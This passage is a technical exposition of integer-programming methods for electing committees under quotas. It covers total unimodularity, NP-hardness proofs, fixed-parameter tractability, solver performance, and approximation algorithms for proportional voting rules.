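The reason is a property of the constraint matrix called total unimodularity. The matrix has one row for each label and one column for each candidate, with a 1 wherever the candidate carries the label. It is totally unimodular if every square submatrix has determinant −1, 0 or 1. EPFL's lecture chapter *Integer Programming* (2018) proves the Hoffman–Kruskal theorem, which implies that if the matrix is totally unimodular and all the limits are whole numbers, every corner of the region of permitted solutions has whole-number coordinates.

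A corner is a point where enough constraints hold with equality to determine all the variables. Cramer's rule expresses each variable there as a ratio of two determinants. The numerator is a whole number and the denominator is 1 or −1, so each variable is a whole number. If a linear program has an optimum over such a region, it has one at a corner, and the simplex method, a standard algorithm, finds it.

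In *Truthful-in-Expectation Mechanism with Constant Maximin-Share Guarantee*, Ma, Tao and Wang (2026) prove the version that applies to committees, with lower and upper limits on two nested systems. They credit Jack Edmonds with showing in 1970 that such matrices are totally unimodular. The proof works by simplifying an arbitrary square submatrix.

1. From each label's row, subtract the rows of the largest selected labels inside it. This does not change the determinant. Within each system, a candidate now has a 1 only in the row of the smallest selected label they carry.
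2. Reverse the signs of all rows from one system. Each column now contains at most one 1 and one −1.
3. If a column has no more than one nonzero entry, expand the determinant along it, which leaves a smaller matrix of the same kind. If every column has both a 1 and a −1, the rows add up to zero, so the determinant is 0.

The constraint on the committee's size fits into either system, because it covers the whole pool, which contains the candidates under every label. Brams's cells fit too. Each cell lies inside a region, so the cells and regions form one system and the specialties form the other. Percentage quotas must be rounded before they enter the program, because the theorem requires whole-number limits.

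The town rule from the opening example shows how the property can fail. The rows for women, juniors and the town have these entries for C, D and E:

| Label | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Juniors | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Town | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The determinant is 2, and dividing by it produced the values of 1/2 in the relaxation. Any two of these labels share a candidate, but neither contains the other, so they cannot belong to the same nested system.

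This also suggests a way to test whether a list of labels splits into two nested systems. In the test, a line joins every two labels that overlap without nesting. The list splits if the labels can be coloured with two colours so that no line joins labels of the same colour, and each colour then forms one of the systems. Bredereck and colleagues give an equivalent polynomial-time test.

### The election as a flow

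When there are two category systems, we can also picture the problem as a flow through a network. In the network for the opening example, without the town rule, three units must flow from the start to the end. The numbers on the outer links are the quotas, and each candidate is a link that can carry at most one unit.

```
start ──0 to 3──► senior ──┬── A (50) ──► men
                           ├── B (45) ──► men
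                           └── D (30) ──► women

start ──1 to 3──► junior ──┬── C (40) ──► men
                           └── E (20) ──► women

men   ──0 to 3──► end
women ──1 to 3──► end
```

"Men" and "women" are each a single point in the network, although the drawing repeats them. A unit of flow along a candidate's link gives that candidate a seat, so the best committee is the flow that collects the most votes. The EPFL chapter shows that the matrix of such a network is totally unimodular, and that some optimal flow therefore uses only whole units whenever the limits are whole numbers.

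The alternating path from A and B to A, C and D reroutes the flow. A new unit goes from the start to "junior" and along C to "men". It then cancels the unit on B, which takes it back to "senior", and continues along D to "women" and the end.

Nested labels add levels to the network. With countries and continents on one side, each unit of flow would pass through a continent and then a country before reaching a candidate. *Prefix-bounded matrices* (2025) notes that the constraint matrix of two nested systems is always a network matrix, the algebraic form of such a network. A third system cannot be added in the same way because each link has only two ends, one for each system.

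### When there are few labels

The problem can also be manageable when there are few labels, even if they do not form one or two nested systems. As with Brams's cells, if a committee includes three candidates with the same combination of labels, they should be the three most popular. The program then needs one whole-number variable for each label combination instead of one for each candidate.

With two levels of seniority and two fields of research, there are only four combinations. Bredereck and colleagues note that one can try every way of dividing the seats among these combinations in O(|C|⁴) time. This also works for rules that link labels, such as admitting only senior economists.

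For larger numbers of labels, a 1983 result by Hendrik Lenstra on integer programs with few whole-number variables gives an algorithm whose running time is polynomial in the number of candidates. The running time can still grow extremely fast with the number of labels, since |L| labels allow up to 2^|L| combinations. The rules must be linear, but they may compare labels, for example by requiring more senior than junior researchers, not counting PhD students.

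## Why a third category system makes the problem hard

With three category systems, even deciding whether a feasible committee exists is NP-hard. For example, a two-seat committee may be impossible to form from four candidates if it must have one northerner and one southerner, one lawyer and one doctor, and one member under 50 and one aged 50 or over.

| Candidate | Region | Profession | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
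| F | north | lawyer | under 50 |
| G | south | doctor | under 50 |
| H | north | doctor | 50 or over |
| J | south | lawyer | 50 or over |

No committee meets the quotas in all three systems, because any two of these candidates share a label. F and G are both under 50, F and H are both from the north, F and J are both lawyers, and each of the other three pairs also shares a label. But for any two of the systems, some committee meets the quotas. F and G meet them for region and profession, F and J for region and age, and F and H for profession and age.

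The LP relaxation doesn't reveal the conflict either. Assigning half a seat to each candidate fills both seats and gives every label exactly one member, so the relaxation has a solution although the integer program has none. With two nested systems, the integer program has a solution whenever the relaxation does.

### The proof by three-dimensional matching

The four candidates are a small instance of three-dimensional matching, which Richard Karp proved NP-hard in 1972. Given three sets X, Y and Z of n elements each, and a list of triples with one element from each set, the problem is to decide whether some n of the triples cover every element exactly once.

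Bredereck and colleagues show that any such problem can be turned into a question about committees:

1. Each triple becomes a candidate.
2. Each element becomes a label, and a candidate carries the labels of the three elements in its triple.
3. Each label has a quota of exactly one.
4. The committee has n seats.

The labels from X form a category system because each triple contains only one element of X, and the same is true of Y and Z. If n triples cover every element once, the corresponding candidates form a committee with exactly one member for each label. Conversely, the members of any feasible committee correspond to n triples that cover every element once. The translation takes polynomial time, since t triples produce t candidates and 3n labels. A polynomial-time algorithm for quotas on three category systems would therefore solve three-dimensional matching, and with it every problem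 in NP, in polynomial time.

The problem remains NP-hard even if an organisation uses only minimums or only maximums. Each of the n members carries one of the n labels from X, so if every label must have at least one member, each has exactly one. A maximum of one for every label has the same effect.

The proof does depend on having many labels. A committee of 20 needs 60 of them, each reserved for a single member.

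### Two systems can be enough

With two category systems, feasibility remains easy to decide as long as each quota permits every number between a minimum and a maximum. If a quota can permit any list of numbers, such as "none or three", feasibility is NP-hard even with two systems.

The proof uses another NP-hard problem, exact cover by 3-sets, which is the problem of deciding whether some of a given collection of three-element sets cover every element exactly once. Bredereck and colleagues turn each set into three candidates, one for each of its elements, and label each candidate with its set and its element. The committee must include either all three candidates from a set or none of them, and exactly one candidate for each element, so it has as many seats as there are elements.

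We can think of the sets as delegations of three people who attend together or not at all, and of the elements as specialties that the committee must cover exactly once each. Suppose there are six specialties and three delegations, whose members have specialties {1, 2, 3}, {3, 4, 5} and {2, 5, 6}. Only the first delegation has specialty 1 and only the second has specialty 4, so both must attend. The committee would then have two members with specialty 3, so no feasible committee exists.

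The problem is hard only because a delegation may send zero or three people, but not one or two. If one or two were allowed, the problem would be trivial, since for each specialty we could choose anyone who has it. Bredereck and colleagues note that the problem stays NP-hard even if no candidate has more than two labels and no label has more than three candidates.

An integer program can express the rule by setting the number of members from a delegation equal to 3y, where y is 0 or 1. Like the earlier rule about an even number of juniors, the constraint has no effect in the relaxation.

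### How far the relaxation can miss

Even when a feasible committee exists, the relaxation can greatly overestimate the best committee's score. Suppose a two-member committee may have at most one lawyer, at most one northerner and at most one person over 65.

| Candidate | Votes | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10 | lawyer, over 65 |
| b | 10 | lawyer, northerner |
| c | 10 | northerner, over 65 |
| d | 0 | none |

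No two of a, b and c can serve together, so the best committee is any one of them with d, for a total of 10 votes. The relaxation gives each of the four candidates half a seat and reaches 15 votes. Its total cannot be higher, because adding the three limits gives 2(x_a + x_b + x_c) ≤ 3.

A solver can correct this error by branching on a. If a is elected, b and c cannot be. If a is not elected, at most one of b and c can be. Both branches have a bound of 10, and the search ends.

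Suppose 40 towns each have four such candidates, and the same three limits apply within each town. The committee has 80 seats. There are still only three category systems, because labels such as "lawyer from the first town" and "lawyer from the second town" belong to the same system. The best committee has 400 votes, but the relaxation gives 600. Branching on one town's candidate a removes only that town's surplus of 5 votes. A solver that used only branching would have to repeat this for all 40 towns, and its tree would end in 2⁴⁰ branches, or about 1.1 trillion.

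A simple cut avoids this work. Since no two of a, b and c can serve together, x_a + x_b + x_c can be at most 1. With one such constraint for each town, the relaxation gives 400 immediately. This is a clique cut. *An overview of mathematical programming solvers* (Huang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) lists it among many other kinds of cut. A clique cut also shows that F, G, H and J cannot fill the committee's two seats, because any two of them clash and so at most one can serve.

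Because the general problem is NP-hard, no polynomial-time method of generating cuts can always close the gap unless P equals NP. When cuts don't close it, the solver has to branch, and the search tree can grow exponentially.

### Why few labels make the problem manageable

In the hard cases above, the number of labels grows with the size of the committee. Most organisations have only a few labels, and for ordinary quotas the difficulty then depends mainly on how many labels there are.

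A problem is fixed-parameter tractable for a parameter p if some algorithm solves it in time f(p) · |I|^O(1), where |I| is the length of the input and f may grow very fast but depends only on p. If |C| is the number of candidates, a running time of 2^p · |C| qualifies, but |C|^p does not, because the exponent of |C| grows with p. For 300 candidates and p = 10, 2^p · |C| is about 307,000, while |C|^p is about 6 × 10²⁴.

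To obtain such an algorithm, Bredereck and colleagues use the program with one whole-number variable for each label combination. For each label combination Y, let z_Y be the number of committee members with it, n_Y the number of candidates with it, and g_Y(z) the total votes of the z most popular of those candidates.

```
maximise     sum of g_Y(z_Y) over all label combinations
subject to   sum of z_Y over all label combinations = k
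             a_g ≤ sum of z_Y over combinations that include g ≤ b_g,  for each label g
             z_Y = 0, 1, …, n_Y,  for each combination Y
```

The function g_Y is not linear, but it is concave, meaning that each additional candidate brings no more votes than the one before. In Brams's example, the three candidates from region A and specialty X had 100, 90 and 85 votes, so g_Y takes the values 0, 100, 190 and 275. A new variable u, which may be fractional, can stand for this score if the program includes three rows:

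```
u ≤ 100z
u ≤ 90z + 10
u ≤ 85z + 20
```

For z = 2, the limits are 200, 190 and 190, so u can be at most 190, which is the correct score. The rows also give the correct limit for the other values of z, and u rises to that limit because the program maximises it. *Mixed Integer Programming with Convex/Concave Constraints* (Bredereck, Faliszewski and colleagues, 2017) proves that concave functions can always be handled by adding fractional variables, without adding any whole-number ones.

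The program in the paper on committees has "minimize" where it should have "maximise". The constraints limit the variable u only from above, so minimising u would let it fall below the true score.

### Lenstra's theorem

The number of whole-number variables now depends on the labels, not the size of the pool. Lenstra's theorem states that integer programs are fixed-parameter tractable with respect to the number of whole-number variables, even if they also have many fractional ones.

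If the region of permitted solutions is wide in every direction, it must contain a point with whole-number coordinates. If it is thin in some direction, only a few parallel slices of whole-number points can cross it, and the algorithm searches each slice separately. Each slice has one fewer whole-number variable, so the algorithm needs at most n rounds of slicing, where n is the number of whole-number variables.

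This determines whether a solution exists. To find the best one, we can require a total of at least T votes and search for the largest T that works by halving the range each time. If the total cannot exceed a million votes, about 20 runs are enough.

After improvements by András Frank, Éva Tardos and Ravi Kannan, the running time is roughly n^(2.5n) times the length of the input. In *The Subspace Flatness Conjecture and Faster Integer Programming*, Reis and Rothvoss (2023) reduced the dependence on n to (log 2n)^O(n) with a randomised algorithm. The algorithm follows from earlier work by Daniel Dadush and their proof of a slightly weaker form of the Subspace Flatness Conjecture, which concerns how far a region must be enlarged before copies of it, one at each point of a grid, cover the whole space.

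These guarantees are far too weak to predict how long it takes to compute the result of an actual election. With two genders, three age bands and five regions, there are 30 label combinations, and 30^75 is more than 10¹¹⁰. The theorem does show that adding candidates increases the running time relatively little if the labels stay the same. In practice, one would give the label-combination program to an ordinary solver.

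### Why this fails for arbitrary lists

The same method does not work if a quota can be any list of permitted numbers. A range needs only two constraints, but a list with many gaps needs extra whole-number variables to choose among the permitted numbers. The number of these variables depends on the lists as well as the labels.

Bredereck and colleagues prove that the problem is W[1]-hard when the parameter is the number of labels. If it were fixed-parameter tractable, every problem in the class W[1] would be too, including finding h points in a network that are all neighbours of one another, with h as the parameter.

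Researchers generally assume that these problems are not fixed-parameter tractable.

The proof uses a version of the network problem in which each point has one of h colours and the task is to find one point of each colour, all neighbours of one another. The proof represents each chosen point by the number of committee members with certain labels. For example, if each colour has nine points, numbered 1 to 9, the pool contains 90 "tens" candidates and 9 "units" candidates for each colour. Electing 40 tens candidates and 4 units candidates for a colour represents choosing point 4 of that colour.

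Three kinds of label enforce this code:

- **Tens:** all tens candidates of a colour share a label, and the permitted numbers are 10, 20, …, 90.
- **Totals:** all candidates of a colour share another label, and the permitted numbers are 11, 22, …, 99. With 40 tens candidates the total must lie between 40 and 49, so it has to be 44, which leaves exactly four units candidates.
- **Pairs:** for each pair of colours, such as red and blue, the red tens candidates and the blue units candidates share a label. If the committee represents red point 4 and blue point 7, it has 47 members with this label. The list permits 47 only if those two points are neighbours.

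Candidates without labels fill the remaining seats. A feasible committee exists exactly when the network contains the required group of points. h colours need 2h + h(h − 1)/2 labels, so five colours need 20 labels however many points the network has. If there are q points of each colour, the same code works with q + 1 in place of ten.

The published proof permits only the numbers 1 to q for the label that covers all candidates of a colour. This would rule out every committee, since at least q + 1 tens candidates must win. Permitting multiples of q + 2 instead (multiples of 11 in the example) corrects the error.

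The lists make this proof possible because they record which points are neighbours. A range contains only two numbers and cannot store that much information.

Trying every way to divide the seats among the label combinations still works for arbitrary lists, but the exponent in the running time grows with the number of combinations.

### Recognising three systems

Even deciding whether a set of labels forms three category systems is NP-hard. The colouring test for two nested systems carries over, with three colours and a line between every two labels that share a candidate. Any network can arise this way, since we can create one candidate for each line, so the test is as hard as colouring any network with three colours, a standard NP-hard problem. Bredereck and colleagues use an equivalent problem in their proof.

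This seldom matters to an organiser, who normally knows which labels are regions and which are age bands. Sorting the labels into three systems would not make the quotas easy to satisfy anyway. The test for two nested systems is more useful.

### What to expect with a few hundred candidates

NP-hardness describes only the worst case, so an election with 300 candidates and three category systems may not be difficult to solve. With the ten labels above for gender, age and region, the original program has 300 yes-or-no variables and 11 rows. The label-combination version has at most 30 whole-number variables.

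Solvers routinely handle much larger programs. *Operational Research* (2023) reports that by the end of the 1990s, researchers were finding proven optima for practical problems with thousands of variables and hundreds of constraints. *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (Koch, Berthold and colleagues, 2022) compares the fastest results from solvers of around 2001 with those from solvers of around 2020, all run on the same modern computer. On problems that both generations could solve within a day, the newer algorithms were about 50 times faster on average. Hardware also became about 20 times faster, making the combined speedup about 1,000 times.

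MIPLIB 2017, a standard collection for testing solvers, has 240 problems, including 149 that no older solver could solve in a full day on the modern computer. The newer solvers solved these 149 in a geometric mean of 104 seconds, and 123 of them took less than ten minutes.

*Benchmarking Optimization Software* (Mittelmann, 2019), a set of slides that Mittelmann updated in March 2026, gives more recent figures. With a limit of two hours per problem, the commercial solver COPT solved 219 of the same 240 problems, while the free solvers HiGHS and SCIP solved 162 and 136. Some of these problems have more than a million rows.

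Neither comparison tested committee elections. Koch and colleagues also warn that developers have tuned their newer solvers on the MIPLIB problems, which may exaggerate the progress. But they note that such collections favour difficult problems, because people rarely submit one that a solver finishes at the first attempt. A typical committee program should be easier than most of these problems.

A small problem can still be hard to solve. *Operational Research* cites the "market split" problems that Gérard Cornuéjols and Milind Dawande designed in the 1990s, which can be very hard for solvers with only about 50 yes-or-no variables. These problems require several weighted sums to hit exact targets, and the weights vary widely. Quotas only count people, so every weight in their rows is 0 or 1, but the proof by three-dimensional matching shows that such rows can also be hard when there are enough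 of them.

Evéquoz and colleagues recommend running simulations before an election, and these give a better idea of the difficulty. If the program is slow, trying another solver may help. Koch and colleagues report that the fastest and slowest of three leading commercial solvers differed by a factor of up to 1,000 on individual problems, although their average speeds were about the same. Just reordering the rows and columns can also change the running time considerably.

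## Voting rules that do more than add up votes

Quotas guarantee seats to categories of candidates, but a sizeable group of voters can still be left without a member it supports. If a committee's score is the total number of votes its members received, one majority can fill all the seats and meet the quotas with its own favourites.

Suppose 100 voters elect four members, at least two of whom must be women. The voters form three blocs, and each voter approves all of their bloc's candidates.

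| Voters | Candidates they approve |
|---|---|
| 66 | A1 and A2 (men), A3 and A4 (women) |
| 26 | B1 and B2 (men) |
| 8 | C1 (man) |

A1 to A4 have the most approvals, 264 in total, and two of them are women. Yet 34 voters approve of nobody on the committee. If the organisers knew the blocs in advance, they could treat them as labels and reserve seats for each. But blocs usually appear only in the ballots, so the voting rule itself has to depend on who supports whom.

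Under the Chamberlin–Courant rule of 1983, each voter has one representative, the member they like best, and the committee's score is the sum of the voters' scores for their representatives. With approval ballots, the score is the number of voters who approve at least one member. Burt Monroe's rule of 1995 also gives each voter one representative, but every member must represent the same number of voters, here 25. Under Proportional Approval Voting, which Thorvald Thiele proposed in 1895, the first committee member a voter approves adds 1 to the score, the second adds 1/2, the third 1/3 and so on.

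A3 and A4 are the only women, so both must win. That leaves five kinds of committee, since A1 and A2 have the same supporters, as do B1 and B2.

| Other two members | Approvals | Chamberlin–Courant | Monroe | Proportional Approval Voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1, A2 | **264** | 66 | 66 | 137.5 |
| A1, B1 | 224 | 92 | **91** | **147** |
| A1, C1 | 206 | 74 | 74 | 129 |
| B1, B2 | 184 | 92 | 76 | 138 |
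| B1, C1 | 166 | **100** | 83 | 133 |

Chamberlin–Courant gives a seat to the bloc of eight, which leaves the bloc of 66 with only two. The other two rules give three seats to the bloc of 66 and one to the middle bloc.

### Assigning each voter a representative

Potthoff and Brams brought integer programming to rules of this kind in *Proportional Representation*. They started from Monroe's system and minimised total misrepresentation, which measures how poorly the members suit the voters they represent. The measure can use approvals, rankings or other information from the ballots. Their method also covers the Chamberlin–Courant rule, a system by Gordon Tullock and a new system called "hierarchical PR". It can handle ties and vacancies too.

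In a standard program for the Chamberlin–Courant rule, x_c again shows whether candidate c is on the committee, and z_vc equals 1 if c represents voter v. The misrepresentation of v by c is d_vc, which can be the number of candidates v ranks above c.

```
minimise     sum of d_vc z_vc over all voters and candidates
size         sum of x_c over all candidates = k
voters       sum of z_vc over all candidates = 1,  for each v
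members      z_vc ≤ x_c,  for each v and c
quotas       a_g ≤ sum of x_c over candidates with label g ≤ b_g,  for each g
choices      x_c, z_vc = 0 or 1
```

Monroe's rule needs one more set of rows, which share the n voters equally among the members, up to rounding:

```
shares       ⌊n/k⌋ x_c ≤ sum of z_vc over all voters ≤ ⌈n/k⌉ x_c,  for each c
```

The quota constraints are the same as for an additive score, because they depend only on who is on the committee. The rest of the program is much larger. An additive score uses only each candidate's total from the ballots, but here 10,000 voters and 100 candidates require a million z variables. These can be allowed to take fractional values without changing the result, since once the x_c are whole numbers, some optimal assignment of voters to members is also whole.

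*Multiwinner Voting with Fairness Constraints*, by Celis, Huang and Vishnoi (2017), gives a worked example in which quotas change a Chamberlin–Courant result. In it, 200 voters fill four seats from eight candidates, and a voter's score for their representative is the number of candidates they rank lower. Without quotas, four men win and every voter is represented by their first choice, for a total score of 1,400. The quotas require two men and two women, and two white and two African-American members. The best committee that meets them scores 1,300, because half the voters keep their first choice and the other half get their second.

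### The program for Proportional Approval Voting

*Single-Peakedness and Total Unimodularity* (Peters, 2016) gives an integer linear program for Proportional Approval Voting. Each voter v has k variables u_v1, …, u_vk, where u_vj represents whether the committee has at least j members that v approves.

```
maximise     sum of u_vj / j over all voters and j = 1, …, k
size         sum of x_c over all candidates = k
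ballots      sum of u_vj over all j ≤ sum of x_c over candidates v approves,  for each v
quotas       a_g ≤ sum of x_c over candidates with label g ≤ b_g,  for each g
choices      x_c = 0 or 1;  0 ≤ u_vj ≤ 1
```

If v approves three members, the ballot row allows the u variables to sum to at most 3. Maximising then sets the three with the largest weights to 1, which gives 1 + 1/2 + 1/3. This works for any weights that never increase from one approved member to the next.

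Voters with identical ballots can share their variables, and a voter who approves only two candidates needs only two. The example with 100 voters then shrinks to three ballot rows, one row for size and one for women:

```
maximise     66(p₁ + p₂/2 + p₃/3 + p₄/4) + 26(q₁ + q₂/2) + 8r₁
size         A1 + A2 + A3 + A4 + B1 + B2 + C1 = 4
ballots      p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + p₄ ≤ A1 + A2 + A3 + A4
             q₁ + q₂ ≤ B1 + B2
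             r₁ ≤ C1
women        A3 + A4 ≥ 2
```

Finding the best committee under Chamberlin–Courant or Proportional Approval Voting is NP-hard even without quotas. Finding an exact answer therefore relies on an integer linear programming solver, and much of the theory concerns how closely fast algorithms can approximate the best committee.

### What greedy algorithms can guarantee

Both rules have submodular scores. A score is submodular if a candidate adds at least as much to a small committee as to any larger committee that includes all the small committee's members. For example, B2 adds 26 to the Chamberlin–Courant score of an empty committee but nothing once B1 is a member.

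The greedy algorithm repeatedly adds the candidate who raises the score most. Without quotas, it always achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible score. No polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee more for submodular scores in general unless P equals NP.

Bredereck and colleagues prove that with quotas on one nested system, the greedy algorithm still guarantees at least 1/2 of the best possible score, provided it adds only candidates who leave a way to complete the committee within the quotas. (Their introduction to the theorem gives the ratio as 1/e, but the theorem and its proof give 1/2.) The proof relies on the fact that the sets of candidates that can be completed in this way form a matroid.

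1. By the exchange property, we can list O's members so that the i-th was still eligible when the algorithm chose its i-th member.
2. The algorithm's choice raised the score at least as much as O's member would have at that point. By submodularity, O's member would add no more at the end.
3. Adding all of O to G therefore raises the score by at most the score of G. The two committees together score at least as much as O, so O scores at most twice as much as G.

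The greedy algorithm can come close to this limit. Suppose a committee must have one man and one woman, and its Chamberlin–Courant score is the number of voters who approve at least one member. Of 100 voters, 51 approve the man M1, and 50 of these also approve W, the only woman. The other 49 approve the man M2. The algorithm picks M1 first and must then add W, who adds nothing to the score of 51. M2 and W would have scored 99.

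Choosing members in pairs avoids this mistake. If half the committee must be men and half women, Bredereck and colleagues' second algorithm repeatedly adds the man and woman who together raise the score most. With h pairs to elect, the members of the best committee who haven't yet been chosen can be grouped into at most h pairs, so adding at least one of these pairs would close at least 1/h of the remaining gap to the best score. After h rounds, the gap is at most (1 − 1/h)^h of the best score. The algorithm therefore guarantees 75% of the best score for two pairs, about 65% for ten, and never less than 1 − 1/e, or about 63%.

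For Chamberlin–Courant with Borda points and equal halves, they go further and give a polynomial-time approximation scheme, a method that can come as close to the optimum as desired. It first chooses h good members, ignoring their labels, with an earlier algorithm by Skowron, Faliszewski and Slinko. It then fills the other h seats so that each label gets half the committee, which cannot lower any voter's score. The first h members alone achieve at least 1 − 2w/h of the highest conceivable score, where w solves w·e^w = h.

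To guarantee 90%, h must be at least 60, which means a committee of 120. For smaller committees, the scheme tries every possible committee. This takes polynomial time because the committee size is bounded, but it is infeasible for a committee of 50.

### Algorithms for overlapping labels

Celis and colleagues study submodular scores with quotas on any set of labels. If each candidate has at most one label, their algorithm reaches 1 − 1/e of the best possible score on average. It first computes a fractional committee with a high score. Then it takes two fractional candidates with the same label and shifts weight from one to the other until one of them reaches 0 or 1, choosing the direction at random so that the expected score doesn't fall. Once each label has at most one fractional candidate, it does the same with pairs of candidates from different labels. Each label's total ends up rounded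 up or down to a whole number, so it stays within the quota.

They also show that equal halves are a favourable special case for Chamberlin–Courant. If there are two disjoint labels and the quotas bar one of them from the committee, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee more than 1 − 1/e of the best possible score under Borda points, unless P equals NP. The proof adds a huge number of barred candidates to each ballot, between the candidates the voter likes and those the voter dislikes. Every voter's score is then close to either the maximum or zero, so the problem becomes one of covering as many voters as possible.

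When candidates can have three or more labels, even checking whether any committee meets the quotas is NP-hard, so Celis and colleagues assume that one does and allow small violations. Their algorithm again rounds a fractional committee at random and gets close to 1 − 1/e of the best score. If there are p labels, the smallest minimum is L and the smallest maximum is U, then the committee may fall short of a minimum by a fraction of up to 2√(ln p / L) and exceed a maximum by a fraction of up to 2√(ln p / U).

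For ten labels, this is about 30% when the limits are near 100. When the smallest minimum is 5, the formula gives more than 100%, so it provides no guarantee. The authors expect people to use such algorithms to choose films or news items, where the selection can be large. Electing a board of 20 needs an exact method because the selection is small.

Small violations depend on the limits being large. Celis and colleagues prove that if all the maximums are 1 and there are many overlapping labels, it is NP-hard even to find a committee that stays within a fixed multiple of those maximums.

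Quotas with only minimums can be easier to handle. If a small part of the committee can satisfy all of them, an algorithm can choose that part first and fill the other seats greedily for the score. The best i members of a k-member committee together have at least i/k of its score, so using a tenth of the seats for the minimums lowers the score by at most a tenth of the optimum, in addition to the greedy algorithm's loss. For quotas with only maximums, one method starts with a high-scoring group that respects the limits and completes it with members of a known feasible committee. Each part respects the limits separately, so the full committee has at most twice the number of members that any limit allows.

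For additive scores, the same paper also shows that an exact algorithm can solve the problem in polynomial time when each candidate has at most two labels, even if the labels do not form two nested systems. We can draw each label as a point and each candidate as a line between two points. Choosing k lines so that every point has a permitted number of them is then a matching problem, which the algorithm solves.

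The earlier town rule is such a case, because only the limits for women, juniors and the town matter and no candidate has all three labels. A matching algorithm would find the best committee in polynomial time, even though the LP relaxation gave a fractional solution.

### Voters on a left–right axis

Structure in the votes can make these rules easier to compute too. Preferences are single-peaked if the candidates can be ordered on a line, such as from left to right politically, so that each voter likes candidates less the further they are from the voter's favourite in either direction. For approval ballots, the corresponding condition is that each voter approves consecutive candidates on the line.

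Peters proves that for such preferences the LP relaxation of the program for Proportional Approval Voting has an integer optimum. When the columns are ordered along the line, the 1s in each ballot row are consecutive. Matrices with this property are totally unimodular, and they remain so when the committee-size row and the u variables are added. The result disproved Edith Elkind and Martin Lackner's conjecture that the rule remains NP-hard for these ballots. Users don't need to find the line first, because an ordinary solver stops after solving the relaxation whenever such a line exists.

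The same holds for a version of the Chamberlin–Courant program in which a voter earns a point for each r such that one of their r favourite candidates is a member. (The printed rows have the inequality between ranks reversed, but the example of how points add up makes the intended direction clear.)

Peters does not consider quotas, but the argument extends to some of them. If the candidates with each label are next to each other on the line, each label's row also has consecutive 1s and the optimum still consists of whole numbers, even when many labels overlap. This could apply to age bands if voters prefer candidates close to a certain age. But men and women are normally scattered along the line, so even a single gender quota can remove this guarantee.

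Suppose P, Q, R and S stand from left to right, and ten voters elect two of them under the approval version of Chamberlin–Courant.

| Approved candidates | P | Q | R | S | P, Q | Q, R | R, S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voters | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The best committees, {P, R} and {Q, S}, each satisfy seven voters. If P and R are women and Q and S are men, neither committee is mixed, and each of the four mixed committees satisfies six voters. With the row x_P + x_R = 1, which requires exactly one woman, the relaxation still scores seven by giving every candidate half a seat, so the solver now has to branch.

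A special-purpose algorithm could still solve this case quickly by moving along the line and counting the women chosen so far. But no pattern in the votes can help with quotas on three category systems in general, because whether a feasible committee exists does not depend on the votes.

### Rules that rank candidates without scoring committees

Some rules have no committee score to maximise. The single transferable vote (STV), for example, eliminates candidates in rounds and passes their votes to the voters' next choices. If the winners violate a quota, STV does not determine which committee should replace them, and Celis and colleagues left that question open.

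Ianovski (2020), in *Electing a committee with dominance constraints*, starts from a voting rule's ranking of the candidates. For a simple form of STV, this is the reverse order of elimination. There are several ways to extend such a ranking to committees. The "leximax" order compares two committees by their best members first, then by their second-best, and so on, while "leximin" starts with their worst members.

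In the opening example, candidates A to E ranked in that order, and the committee of three had to include a woman and a junior. Leximax elects A, B and E because B ranks above C and D. Leximin elects A, C and D because D ranks above E. The organisation therefore has to choose an extension before the vote.

A solver can find the leximax committee by going down the ranking and electing each candidate who can join those already elected in a feasible committee. This is the greedy rule that failed to maximise votes with two category systems. To find the leximin committee, the solver goes up from the bottom of the ranking and excludes each candidate if a feasible committee remains without them.

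Neither extension records which voters supported which candidates. If a quota removes a minority bloc's only committee member, the replacement may come from the majority, so applying the quota can undo STV's protection of minorities.

Ianovski also adds constraints of the form "at least as many X as Y". Requiring at least as many Democrats as Republicans, and vice versa, gives the two parties equal numbers of seats and leaves room for independents. Reserving half the seats for each party would exclude independents.

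These comparisons can make the problem NP-hard even if no candidate has more than one label, which is the easiest case for ordinary quotas. Ianovski's proof uses one candidate for each point and each line of a network, and gives every candidate a different label. A line's candidate can win only if the candidates for both its endpoints win, and only the lines' candidates have votes. A committee of h + h(h − 1)/2 members can win h(h − 1)/2 votes only if the network has h points that are all neighbours of one another.

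For disjoint labels, Ianovski gives a polynomial-time algorithm if the comparisons form a tree. The quotas can require at least as many nurses as doctors and at least as many doctors as managers, but they cannot require at least as many nurses as managers and at least as many doctors as managers without also comparing nurses and doctors. The algorithm works for additive scores, leximax and leximin, since all three meet its requirement that adding the same people to two committees of equal size never reverses their order.

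### Requirements drawn from a database

Some requirements are hard to express with labels and counts. The organisers of a conference may want each topic covered by a programme committee member who has published on it, and no member serving alongside their own doctoral supervisor. Yona and Kimelfeld (2025), in *Using Database Dependencies to Constrain Approval-Based Committee Voting*, let organisers write such rules as constraints on a database in which the committee is an extra table.

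Two standard kinds of database constraint can express conditions on a committee. A tuple-generating dependency requires certain members to exist, such as someone who has published on each topic. A denial constraint forbids certain combinations, such as a student serving with their supervisor. Neither kind expresses ranges, so a rule such as "between three and five women" still needs a quota constraint in the integer program.

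When a voting rule only adds up votes, the difficulty of choosing a committee depends on whether a candidate can have several entries in the same table. For example, a candidate has one home region but may have published on many topics.

| Requirement | One entry per candidate in each table | Several entries allowed |
|---|---|---|
| A member for every item on one list | polynomial time | NP-hard |
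| The same for two separate lists | polynomial time | NP-hard |
| The same for three or more lists | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| No two members share an entry | polynomial time | NP-hard |

The left column follows the usual pattern of category systems. If no two members may share an employer and each candidate has only one employer, we can keep the most popular candidate from each employer and elect the top k of those. If candidates can have several employers, the problem includes, as a special case, finding a large set of points in a network where no two are neighbours.

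Yona and Kimelfeld translate the constraints into rows of a mixed-integer program. A forbidden pair becomes x_c + x_d ≤ 1, and "someone for each topic" becomes a sum that must be at least 1. Conditional constraints need extra yes-or-no variables. The program works for any voting rule whose score for a voter depends on how many committee members the voter approves and how many candidates they approve in total. For each possible number of approved members, a row limits the voter's score only if the voter approves exactly that many members.

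Three simplifications make the program smaller: grouping identical ballots, omitting numbers of approved members that a ballot cannot produce, and replacing each set of mutually conflicting pairs with a single clique constraint. In tests on hotel and film ratings, together they removed about 87% of the program's rows.

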